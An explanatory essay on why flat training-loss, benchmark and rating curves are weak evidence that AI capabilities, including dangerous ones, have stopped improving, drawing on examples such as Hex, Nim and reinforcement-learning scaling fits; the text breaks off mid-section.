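# What plateaus in AI training and rating curves say about future dangerous capabilities

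## What a flat training curve is, and what people infer from it

In machine learning, a plateau is a stretch of a curve where any change is too small to distinguish from measurement noise. The curve may track an AI system's errors during training, its rating against other players, or its score on a standard test. Plateaus are common. A small network learning arithmetic can make the same errors for thousands of training steps, and chatbots from rival companies can score within a point or two of each other on the same exam. People who see a plateau often conclude that the underlying ability has reached its limit.

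That conclusion matters in practice when the ability is a dangerous capability, meaning one that could cause severe harm, such as helping to build biological weapons or automating cyberattacks. Many developers have committed to measuring such abilities and strengthening their safeguards according to the results. A developer who believes an ability has stopped growing has a reason to test for it less. That belief is sometimes right, but a flat curve shows only that a particular measure has stopped changing, and drawing a conclusion about harm from it requires several further assumptions.

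### What the curves measure

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps to reduce an error score called the loss. A language model's loss is based on how well it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) calculates the loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then averaging over all the tokens in the text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and at one quarter the loss would be 1.39. Some papers report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss (2 and 4 in these examples), so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. Raschka notes that the loss measures how well the model predicts text, not how many tasks it solves.

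Loss on the training text can fall just because the network memorises the text. Researchers therefore also test the network on examples held back from training, and often report its accuracy, the share of answers it gets right. Loss can fall without accuracy changing, for example when the network's confidence in an already correct answer rises from 60% to 95%.

Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The model attempts tasks, and a program or a judge gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Average reward depends on the tasks as well as on the model, so it can stay level through months of learning if the developer swaps in harder problems as the model improves. A rating, such as the Elo rating in chess, summarises wins and losses against particular opponents, so it depends on who they are.

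### One run, many runs, and the calendar

Any of these measures can go on the vertical axis. Much of the confusion about plateaus comes from the horizontal one.

The simplest curve tracks a single training run. Researchers save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and measure each one. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports the loss of a small open language model, Pythia 160M, on a fixed sample of text. The loss was 3.734 at step 1,000, 3.140 at step 2,000, 2.801 at step 5,000 and 2.677 at step 10,000. It fell by 0.59 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and by 0.12 between steps 5,000 and 10,000. The curve is flattening, as nearly all such curves do, but it is not flat. When such a curve does go flat, the result applies to one network of one size, trained on one body of data with one set of training choices.

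A different curve compares many finished runs, each using more compute, the amount of calculation done in training. It shows how performance changes as compute increases. Researchers usually draw the horizontal axis on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step multiplies the compute by the same factor. A small model's training curve can level off completely while the curve across runs of different sizes is still steep, in which case the way past the plateau is to train a bigger model.

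News reports mostly concern a third kind of curve, which tracks the best released model over calendar time. The research group Epoch AI publishes one using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many standard tests into a single scale of model ability. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason. That slope depends on compute, data, new methods, companies' release decisions and which company is in front. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that opened in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 speed-up occurred in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their own slope roughly doubled. A calendar curve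 can therefore stay flat while a company in second place is improving quickly, and it won't show that progress until that company takes the lead.

A recent case shows why the choice of axis matters. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fits two straight lines to the data, which cover 13 models tested on a fixed set of unseen code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, calculated from the same data, fell by roughly 2% a year in the first period and roughly 14% a year in the second.

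Someone looking at the slow stretch in 2025 could easily have concluded that pretraining was finished. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commentator gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and then applied the accumulated research and spare compute more or less at once. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as an established fact. If it is correct, progress nearly flattened when plotted against time, but might never have flattened when plotted against compute, which hardly grew during those two years. Raschka asks for a plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would go a long way towards settling the matter.

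*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but grants that the set of unseen code is small. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern about the tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens make each guess harder. If nobody corrected for the change, it would have raised the later models' loss and hidden part of a real improvement.

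### How flat is flat

No measured curve is perfectly level, so "flat" has to mean flat over some window and relative to some amount of noise. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, give a definition that anyone can check. Take the highest and lowest loss in the window, divide the first by the second, and subtract one:

v = (max L / min L) − 1

If v is at most 0.1, they call the window a 10% plateau. This definition avoids judging flatness by eye, but the 10% is a tolerance, not an estimate of noise. A loss that fell steadily from 3.0 to 2.75 would pass, with v = 0.09, even though the network was clearly improving. The length of the window matters just as much, since almost any slow trend will pass if the window is short enough.

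A statistical definition replaces the tolerance with a measurement of how much the score varies by chance. *Signal and Noise* (2025) considers measuring this by retraining a model from different random starting points, by retraining it on the same data in a different order, or by tracking the variation between checkpoints, over either a full run or its last stretch. It uses the final checkpoints and defines noise as the standard deviation of their scores divided by their average score. This requires no extra training, but variation within one run is weak evidence of how much a second run might differ.

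Tests also add noise, because they contain a limited number of questions. A model that gets a share s of n questions right has a standard error of about √(s(1−s)/n), which is 1.8 percentage points for a score of 80% on 500 questions. A second model counts as worse at the usual 95% confidence level only if the gap exceeds 1.96 times the two models' combined standard error, or about 5 points here. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to the leading models on 60 tests, but by default it replaces n with √n so that a few enormous tests do not dominate the comparison. On the 500-question test, the gap would then have to exceed about 26 points. That may be a reasonable choice for comparing tests, but it means that two people who apply different stated standards to the same pair of scores can both be correct when they disagree about whether the line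 between them is flat.

A plateau is a claim that the change over a stated window is smaller than the change a stated source of noise would produce. It therefore means that no change was detected. If a model gains one point a month and the test cannot detect differences smaller than five points, the curve will look flat for about five months. A careful report of a plateau would also give the largest rise the data cannot exclude, which for a dangerous capability is more useful than the word "flat".

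### From a plateau to safety

In November 2026, Stanford's AI100 study reported that scaling was hitting limits, according to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*, an article for The Next Web. Ten days later, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Both can be true, because returns from scaling can shrink while overall capability improves. Only overall capability matters for safety, and drawing a conclusion about it from a flat curve requires five premises.

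1. The curve is flat beyond noise. This is false if the window is too short, or the test too small, to show a rise that really took place.
2. The measure would have moved had the ability moved. This is false if the score has no room left at the top, or if it averages away the part that changed.
3. Nothing is building up unseen. This is false if the network is changing internally in a way that will later produce a jump in performance.
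4. The method, compute and tools will stay as they are. This is false once a developer trains the model differently or on a larger scale, or a user connects it to better software.
5. The measured ability stands for the dangerous one. This is false if a model can stand still on the test while getting better at the thing that does harm.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each had a probability of 0.9 and they were independent, the probability that all five are true would be only 0.59. They are probably not independent, and the figure is an illustration, but it shows how quickly confidence falls when an argument depends on several steps, even if each is plausible.

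A curve can flatten because the test has stopped tracking ability, as happened with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that for years served as a general yardstick for language models. The newsletter Understanding AI lists scores of 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%, and the gains had to shrink however capable the models were.

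An average loss can also hide changes in individual skills. *Copying Before Suppression* tracked Pythia 160M's accuracy on a narrow task, working out which of two people named in a sentence should come next. Accuracy fell below chance and then recovered, while the model's overall loss fell without interruption. A skill can also improve while the average stays flat. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that something like this happens often. They split the overall loss into the losses on groups of similar examples and found sudden improvements that the overall loss had smoothed over.

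The clearest evidence that changes can build up unseen comes from toy problems. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained small networks to add numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock. In a window they had fixed beforehand, the training loss varied by less than 8% in every run while accuracy on unseen sums climbed from zero to above 90%, an instance of the late generalisation that researchers call grokking. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) studied small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on artificial tasks and found internal progress before the sudden improvement. Two side effects of the plateau, repetitive output and internal states that become nearly alike, also appeared early in the pretraining of real language models. These results show that a model can keep changing while its loss is flat, but not how often this happens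 in large models late in training, which a regulator would want to know.

The assumption that methods will stay the same has the worst record of the five. Anthropic's Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, so it does not measure what that stage adds, which has been a great deal. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same but whose capability scores were 127 and 149. Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He attributes OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to later stages of training, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

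*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much ability grows when loss does not. Ivanov made the estimate because Pachocki wants developers to use loss in shared safety standards, with common limits that each would promise not to cross until its safeguards were ready. Such a limit would be a deliberate plateau. Ivanov fitted the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to the loss of the underlying pretrained model and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the pace of the best open models over the period (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading closed models. An actual limit would push the companies that develop them to put more effort into everything except pretraining, which would, if anything, make the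 growth faster.

Whether a measured ability indicates a dangerous one depends on who is using the model and what they lack. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. In one study it cites, non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found no significant effect of AI on completing the multistage work, so judging by the written test alone would have overstated the danger. But if written scores can rise without a measurable gain in laboratory work, a flat written score is weak evidence that laboratory ability isn't changing. A flat written score is even weaker evidence about cyberattacks,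 where CSIS finds abilities advancing faster than elsewhere, partly because training favours skills that are easy to check.

### What flatness does to the probabilities

Bayes' rule shows how little we can conclude from a plateau alone. Each explanation has a prior, its probability before the evidence comes in. The rule multiplies each prior by a likelihood, the probability of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, then rescales the products to add up to one. The results are the posterior probabilities.

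Suppose that a curve has gone flat and that there are five candidate explanations, of which exactly one is true:

- a task ceiling, where the system is at the best score that any system could reach
- a method ceiling, where this way of training has levelled off though another could go higher
- saturation, where the best systems all score near the top of the test and it can no longer tell them apart
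- the opponent pool, where a rating has stopped moving because of who else is playing
- delayed change, where learning is under way and the score has yet to show it

Suppose each of the five explanations has a prior probability of 0.2 and predicts a flat curve with the same likelihood, say 0.8. Prior times likelihood is then 0.16 for each, these products sum to 0.8, and each posterior is 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.2, the same as the prior. Any other shared likelihood would also cancel, so a flat curve does not help us choose among these explanations. It does count against a sixth possibility, that the ability is rising and the measure is tracking it.

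Now suppose someone gives the same checkpoints a harder test, and later checkpoints score clearly higher than earlier ones. We would expect this result under saturation, so let its likelihood be 0.9 under saturation and 0.1 under each of the other four explanations. Multiplying by the prior of 0.2 gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for saturation and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for each of the others. These products sum to 0.26, so the posterior for saturation is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69.

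| Explanation | Prior | After the flat curve | If the harder test separates the checkpoints | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task ceiling | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Method ceiling | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Saturation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Opponent pool | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Delayed change | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

The last column shows that if the harder test also comes out flat, saturation is all but eliminated, but the result doesn't help decide among the remaining explanations. In this example, the two ceilings together rise from 0.40 to 0.49, and delayed change rises by as much as either of them. A developer who took the second flat result as confirmation of a limit would therefore be reading too much into it. Separating a method ceiling from delayed change would take a different observation, such as a look at the network's internals or a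 run with a different training method.

Real cases are less symmetrical. An opponent pool can explain a flat rating but not a flat loss, so its prior should be zero for a loss curve. The height of a plateau also matters, since a series of MMLU scores that levels off at 91% is much more likely under saturation than one that levels off at 55%. A developer also can't keep adding harder tests and multiplying the likelihoods. A second test that separated the checkpoints with the same likelihoods would raise the probability of saturation to 0.95 only if it were independent of the first, and two tests that use the same style of question are likely to share the same faults.

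## Limits set by the task itself

A curve may flatten because systems have reached the task's ceiling, the best score that any system could get. This is the only explanation for a flat curve that permanently rules out further improvement on that measure. But it is also a claim about systems that nobody has built yet, so scores from existing systems cannot prove it, even if many of them level off at the same point. Proving it requires establishing the best possible score independently of the curve.

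For some games, mathematics or exhaustive search can establish the limit. In noughts and crosses, a computer can check every line of play and confirm that neither side can force more than a draw. For an exam, counting the faulty questions gives a rough ceiling on scores, as it did for MMLU. For prediction tasks, the argument for a limit comes from information theory.

### The loss that no model can remove

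Suppose a model has to predict a biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The best it can do is to give heads a probability of 0.9, and its average loss is then −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.325. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.441. Training could remove the difference of 0.116, but nothing could remove the 0.325, because it comes from the coin. In general,

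L(q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

where p is the true probability of each outcome and q is the model's prediction. H(p) is the entropy of p, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction is from the truth, and it is zero only when the two match. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split the loss of a language model in the same way, averaging over contexts. The entropy term is the irreducible loss.

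*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a ceiling on reliability, R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y). X is the input, Y is the correct output, H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, and I(X;Y) is the amount by which knowing X reduces that uncertainty. R* is 1 for arithmetic, because the question determines the answer. It is lower for a medical diagnosis made from a short description, because the answer depends on facts that the description leaves out. No model can exceed R*, but supplying the missing facts raises it.

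Estimates of how predictable English is show how easily people mistake a limit on the input for a limit of the task. Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next character of a text, and he took the results to suggest that predictability levelled off once they had seen about 100 characters. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports the same test with language models and much longer passages. On web text, the loss per character was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters. Only poetry seemed to reach a plateau.

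Nobody knows the true probabilities for natural text, so researchers estimate the irreducible loss by fitting a formula to many training runs. The usual one is the "Chinchilla" scaling law, which a DeepMind team published in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights in the model, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain if N and D were both infinite. The DeepMind team estimated E at 1.69. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed part of the data from a published chart, refitted the formula and got 1.82. The DeepMind team later confirmed that its fitting procedure had stopped too early. A model with a loss of 1.90 could reduce it by at most 0.21 on the first estimate and 0.08 on the second.

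The choice of formula can matter even more. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports that the Chinchilla formula implies a substantial floor for computer code, whereas a rival formula called Farseer puts it near zero. Even with one formula, the data may not determine a single fit. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched four published sets of training runs for alternative fits that matched the data at least as well as the standard procedure's fit. When extrapolated, these fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. A fitted E is useful for planning, but using it to prove a ceiling is circular, because it comes from the flattening that it is supposed to explain.

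### Hex: a plateau at perfect play

Board games offer a cleaner test because perfect play is known for some of them. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped grid, and each tries to connect their own two sides. Jones (2021) used Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* because a bigger board makes the game harder without changing the rules.

Jones trained about 200 agents with AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a network learns only by playing against itself. At each turn, the network proposes promising moves and a tree search explores what could follow from them, which usually produces a better move than the network's first guess. The network then trains on the moves the search chose and on who won. Board sizes ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and network sizes ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the agents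 during training, had them play 1,024 games per pairing, and computed Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win.

Only the differences between ratings matter in such a system, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would change nothing. To fix the scale, Jones set the rating of a program called MoHex to zero, because MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Over a pair of games with the colours swapped, nobody can do better than break even against a perfect player, so zero is the highest possible rating. Jones's best agents broke even with MoHex over 128 games.

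On every board, the curve starts flat at the level of random play, climbs, and goes flat again at zero. For the best agent at each level of compute, Jones fitted the climb as

rating = 510 log₁₀ C − 430 b − 4,400

where C is the training compute in arithmetic operations and b is the width of the board. The rating cannot rise above zero or fall below random play, which the fit puts at 570 − 270b. During the climb, ten times the compute adds about 510 points, and an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of their games. Each extra row and column multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by 10^(430/510), or about 7. The table gives values calculated from the fit.

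| Board | Rating of random play | Compute at which play starts to improve | Compute for perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −240 | 4.9 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 5×5 | −780 | 2.1 × 10¹¹ | 7.0 × 10¹² |
| 7×7 | −1,320 | 8.7 × 10¹¹ | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 9×9 | −1,860 | 3.7 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |

(Jones's text says that the gap between random and perfect play grows by 500 points per board size, and that the compute needed for any improvement grows fourfold. The fitted parameters give 270 points and about twofold. The gap of 2,000 points that Jones quotes for the 9×9 board agrees with the parameters.)

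On the 9×9 board, going from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations raises the agent's rating from −620 to −110. The next tenfold increase adds only 110 points, because the agent has almost no room left to improve before it plays perfectly. The comparison with MoHex shows that this is a real task ceiling. The shape of the curve doesn't show this, because individual training runs also flattened, each at its own level, and Jones's curves keep only the best result at each level of compute.

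### Nim: a plateau below perfect play

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The game has had a complete solution since 1901. The player to move writes the heap sizes in binary and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, that player loses against perfect play. Otherwise, the player can win by making every count even. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the units column contains five ones and the eights column contains one, both odd counts. The player can win by removing the whole heap of nine, which makes every count even.

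In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style agents on that five-heap board, on a six-heap board that added a heap of 11, and on a seven-heap board that also added a heap of 13. They rated each new agent by its games against all its predecessors. The rating rose quickly with five heaps and more slowly with six. With seven, it was largely flat after about 420 rounds of training.

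The seven-heap agent had not mastered the game, though its ratings alone might have suggested that it had. Zhou and Riis could check because the game's solution gives the right answer for every position. They tested how well the network could tell winning positions from losing ones, a task on which guessing scores 50%. Accuracy reached 90% with five heaps and just over 60% with six, but stayed around 50% with seven. The network's choice of moves on the seven-heap board was also barely better than random. From the opening position, a search of more than four million simulations gave only about 1% of its weight to each of two winning moves.

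Their explanation is parity, the question of whether a count is odd or even. In chess or Go, someone who sees most of the board can usually make a reasonable guess about who is ahead. In Nim, hiding part of the position can make the rest useless for judging who is ahead, so a network gains nothing from a partial understanding. Self-play makes this worse because the network learns from the results of its own games. When it plays badly, many of those results mislabel the positions. Training on those labels yields a poor network, which misdirects the search and leads to more bad labels.

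Two control experiments support this account. When Zhou and Riis changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps, which removes parity from the winning strategy, the same kind of agent learned to play optimally within ten rounds. When they kept the normal rules but replaced the network with a lookup table, the agent chose moves about twice as accurately. However, they ran both controls with five heaps, where the rating hadn't stalled, and the table was no better than the network at judging who was winning. They also say they did not search widely over network designs and settings. The experiments make parity a plausible cause of the seven-heap plateau but don't prove that it is the only one.

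Later work shows that changing the training can get a network past such a plateau. In *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis (2024) trained networks on a million correctly labelled positions from a 20-heap game. A network that saw only the current position chose a winning move about 8% of the time. One that also saw the previous position stalled near 54% and then rose above 99.9%. This was a much easier problem than self-play because the labels were perfect. The counts in the previous position were also always even, so comparing the two positions revealed what needed fixing. Still, the result shows that a network can learn far more about Nim than the stalled agents did.

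Standard AlphaZero agents also make mistakes in games other than Nim. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) checked them against exact solvers for Connect Four and for Chomp, a game in which players bite pieces off a grid. In Connect Four and on two rectangular Chomp boards, all 60 games examined in each setting contained mistakes. Adding hints from the solver during training produced 60 perfect games out of 60 on a 10×11 Chomp board, 34 on a 9×10 board, and none in Connect Four.

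When the curves flattened, agents had nothing left to gain in Hex but had barely begun to learn seven-heap Nim. Without MoHex and the binary rule for comparison, the two curves would support the same guess about how much agents had left to learn.

An agent at the ceiling may still misplay some positions. Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in every position. Their five-heap agent gave the correct opening move a probability of 97.9%. In a later position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4% to a losing move, and four million simulations did not correct the error. Match results against MoHex show that Jones's best agents were champions, but not whether they were experts.

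### Does any dangerous capability have a known optimum?

Some parts of harmful tasks have provable limits. Nobody can guess a random six-digit code with a better than one-in-a-million chance per attempt, and training can't change that. But an attacker who tricks the owner into revealing the code doesn't have to guess. This is a practical example of Majumdar's point about missing information. A ceiling proved for a model in a closed test may therefore not apply once the model has internet access and people to talk to.

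It is much harder to see how a whole dangerous capability could have a known optimum. The equivalent of MoHex for cyberattacks would have to find the best possible attack on every target, including targets whose defenders keep changing them. Success with biological weapons depends on materials, equipment and practical skill, which no solver covers. A fixed optimum is even less likely under CSIS's definition of a dangerous capability, which depends on the constraint a particular person faces. A test of such a capability can have a known maximum score, but that maximum only limits what the test can measure.

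When a task has no known optimum, Majumdar infers one from the scores, using a measure from Akhtar and colleagues of how closely the top models' scores bunch together. On most writing tests, the best models bunch well below full marks, which Majumdar takes as a sign that the tasks depend on information no model has. That may be right for writing, where readers disagree about what is good. But models trained in similar ways could also bunch together because they share a weakness, as successive Nim agents did. For a dangerous capability, mistaking a shared weakness for a ceiling would be a serious error, because one new training method could remove the weakness from every model at once.

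A more modest argument is that some tasks have ceilings so low that a plateau on them is harmless, even if it is not evidence about broader tasks. For example, an agent that plays perfect Hex on a 3×3 board cannot get any better at that game and is no cause for concern.

The claim of harmlessness holds only if perfect performance is harmless. If the task is to write a working protocol for making a pathogen, perfect performance is the worst case. The computation needed to reach a given score can also keep falling after the score has stopped rising. Jones found that each tenfold increase in training compute let an agent keep the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the computation during play, until there was no search left to cut. If a dangerous ability stayed at its ceiling while the computation needed to use it fell that much, many more people would be able to use it.

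Almost nothing can be learned about wider tasks from a plateau on a narrow one. Jones could predict results on large boards from results on small ones, and the predictions improved rapidly as more small boards were included in the fit. But the predictions relied on where each curve rose and where it reached zero, and the length of the flat stretch afterwards added nothing. According to the fit, agents reach perfect play on the 3×3 board at 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, before play on the 9×9 board has started to improve. Someone who tracked only the 3×3 board as compute increased would have seen a flat line during the entire rise from random to perfect play on the 9×9 board.

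## Limits set by the training method

The seven-heap Nim agents had reached the limit of their training method, not of the game. Zhou and Riis could tell because Nim has a known solution. Nobody has such a solution for proving theorems or writing software, so researchers have to estimate a method's limit from the learning curve, then change the method and see whether the limit moves.

### Fitting a curve to reinforcement learning

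Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a formula that would predict how far a reinforcement learning run would get. They trained a language model with 8 billion weights on maths problems whose answers a program could check. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each of 1,000 held-out problems 16 times, and they recorded the pass rate, the average share of attempts that were correct. They fitted a sigmoid, a curve that looks like a stretched S when compute is on a logarithmic scale:

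R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of training, where a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour.
- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never quite reaches.
- C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its eventual gain.
- B controls how steeply the curve climbs.

At three times C_mid, for example, a run has made 75% of its eventual gain if B is 1, and 90% if B is 2.

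The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Early comparisons between design choices ran for about 4,000 GPU-hours each, and the longest single run lasted 100,000. When Khatri and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the first half of that run, leaving out the first 1,500 hours, it predicted the second half closely. The fit put the ceiling at 0.645, and the real curve levelled off near 0.65. They ran a shorter version three times to see how much the fitted ceiling varied by chance, and settled on an error margin of 0.02.

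The ceiling depended on the training recipe, and one of the clearest shifts came from changing the numerical precision. In this kind of reinforcement learning, one program runs the model to produce answers while another updates its weights. The two programs calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update rule uses the ratio of those probabilities, so even small mismatches distort what the model learns. Calculating the model's final layer with 32 bits per number raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Someone who had seen only the first curve could have mistaken 0.52, which was partly a result of rounding, for the limit of reinforcement learning on these problems.

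The fix did not help everywhere. Khatri and colleagues combined the best option for each design choice into a finished recipe, and removing the fix from that recipe barely changed the ceiling of the 8-billion-weight model, although a larger model still did better with it. The jump from 0.52 to 0.61 therefore belongs to a particular combination of settings. Within the finished recipe, most individual choices affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling and had little effect on the ceiling itself. Other changes did raise it:

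| Version of the finished recipe | Ceiling (A) | C_mid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Batch size raised from 768 to 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Each problem has a correct answer, so the highest possible score is 1 unless some questions are faulty. All of these curves level off well below 1.

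A method with a higher ceiling can look worse for a long time. According to the fitted parameters, after 5,000 GPU-hours the standard recipe has made 79% of its eventual gain, while the version with bigger batches has made only 21%. A researcher comparing them at that point would keep the standard recipe, which has the lower ceiling. In runs with small batches, scores on separate tests also stagnated early, while the pass rate on held-out problems was still rising.

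### How little an early curve reveals about the ceiling

The forecast for the 100,000-hour run used data from well past the midpoint, where the curve had already begun to bend. Long before C_mid, the formula is approximately

R(C) ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀)(C / C_mid)^B

so a higher ceiling and a later midpoint can cancel each other out. Suppose two methods both start with a pass rate of 0.20. One has A = 0.60, C_mid = 5,000 and B = 1.5. The other has A = 0.80, C_mid = 8,000 and B = 1.37.

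| GPU-hours | Pass rate if the ceiling is 0.60 | Pass rate if the ceiling is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| 2,000 | 0.281 | 0.278 |
| 3,000 | 0.327 | 0.324 |
| 4,000 | 0.367 | 0.367 |
| 16,000 | 0.541 | 0.633 |
| 100,000 | 0.596 | 0.782 |

For the first 4,000 GPU-hours, the curves never differ by more than about 0.003. With 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, random sampling error alone gives each measurement a standard error of up to 0.004. Measuring many checkpoints would help, but training adds further fluctuations, and a small error in the early data could move the estimated ceiling by 0.20.

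The choice of formula can have an even larger effect. Researchers who study pretraining usually fit a power law, here R = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to their longest run and got a ceiling of 1.0 using the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, but 0.74 when they started from 5,000. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. The two formulas have almost the same shape once C is far above C_mid, so the power law's error came from fitting it to the early part of the curve, where they differ. The sigmoid has done better on a few runs, including this one, but it may not do better on others.

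Later work tested such forecasts on a wider range of tasks. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family twice, once on maths and once on maths and code. They fitted both the sigmoid and a straight line against the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps of each run. The straight line must fail eventually, because it has no ceiling and a pass rate cannot exceed 1. But both formulas fitted those steps extremely well and were often almost indistinguishable.

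Cheng and colleagues then extended the runs to nearly twice the compute. The maths run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on maths and code bent towards a plateau, as the sigmoid had predicted. Forecasts were reliable for maths tests and for the average over all tests, but less so for coding and planning. They also prove that, in a simplified model of training, both formulas closely match the true curve over a short enough stretch. A good sigmoid fit is therefore weak evidence that a ceiling exists and even weaker evidence of where it is.

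These studies tested forecasts at up to about three times the compute used to fit them. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from its o1 reasoning model to the next, o3. A single new generation of models can therefore use far more compute than the forecasts were tested on. It will often also change the underlying model and the training data, which the formula assumes are fixed.

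### Why a problem-setter stops helping

One way to get past a plateau is to keep giving the model new problems of the right difficulty. In self-play for language models, a problem-setter writes problems, a solver attempts them, and both learn from the results. In principle, this can supply useful problems indefinitely, but Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that existing versions plateau. They traced one cause to how the setter is rewarded.

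The experiment used 3,323 maths problems, from school to undergraduate level, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Copies of one 7-billion-weight model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, acted as setter and solver. In each of about 200 rounds, the setter wrote a simpler, related problem for every problem still unsolved. The solver made eight attempts at each original problem and each new one. It then trained on its correct proofs, except those for problems it already solved more than half the time.

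The setter earned nothing for a problem that the solver never solved or that was among the easiest 30% in the batch. For any other problem, the reward was one minus the solve rate, so a problem that the solver proved once in eight attempts earned 0.875. This rewards problems that are hard but possible. However, the reward is the same whether a problem is hard because it is a real step towards a difficult theorem or only because it is convoluted.

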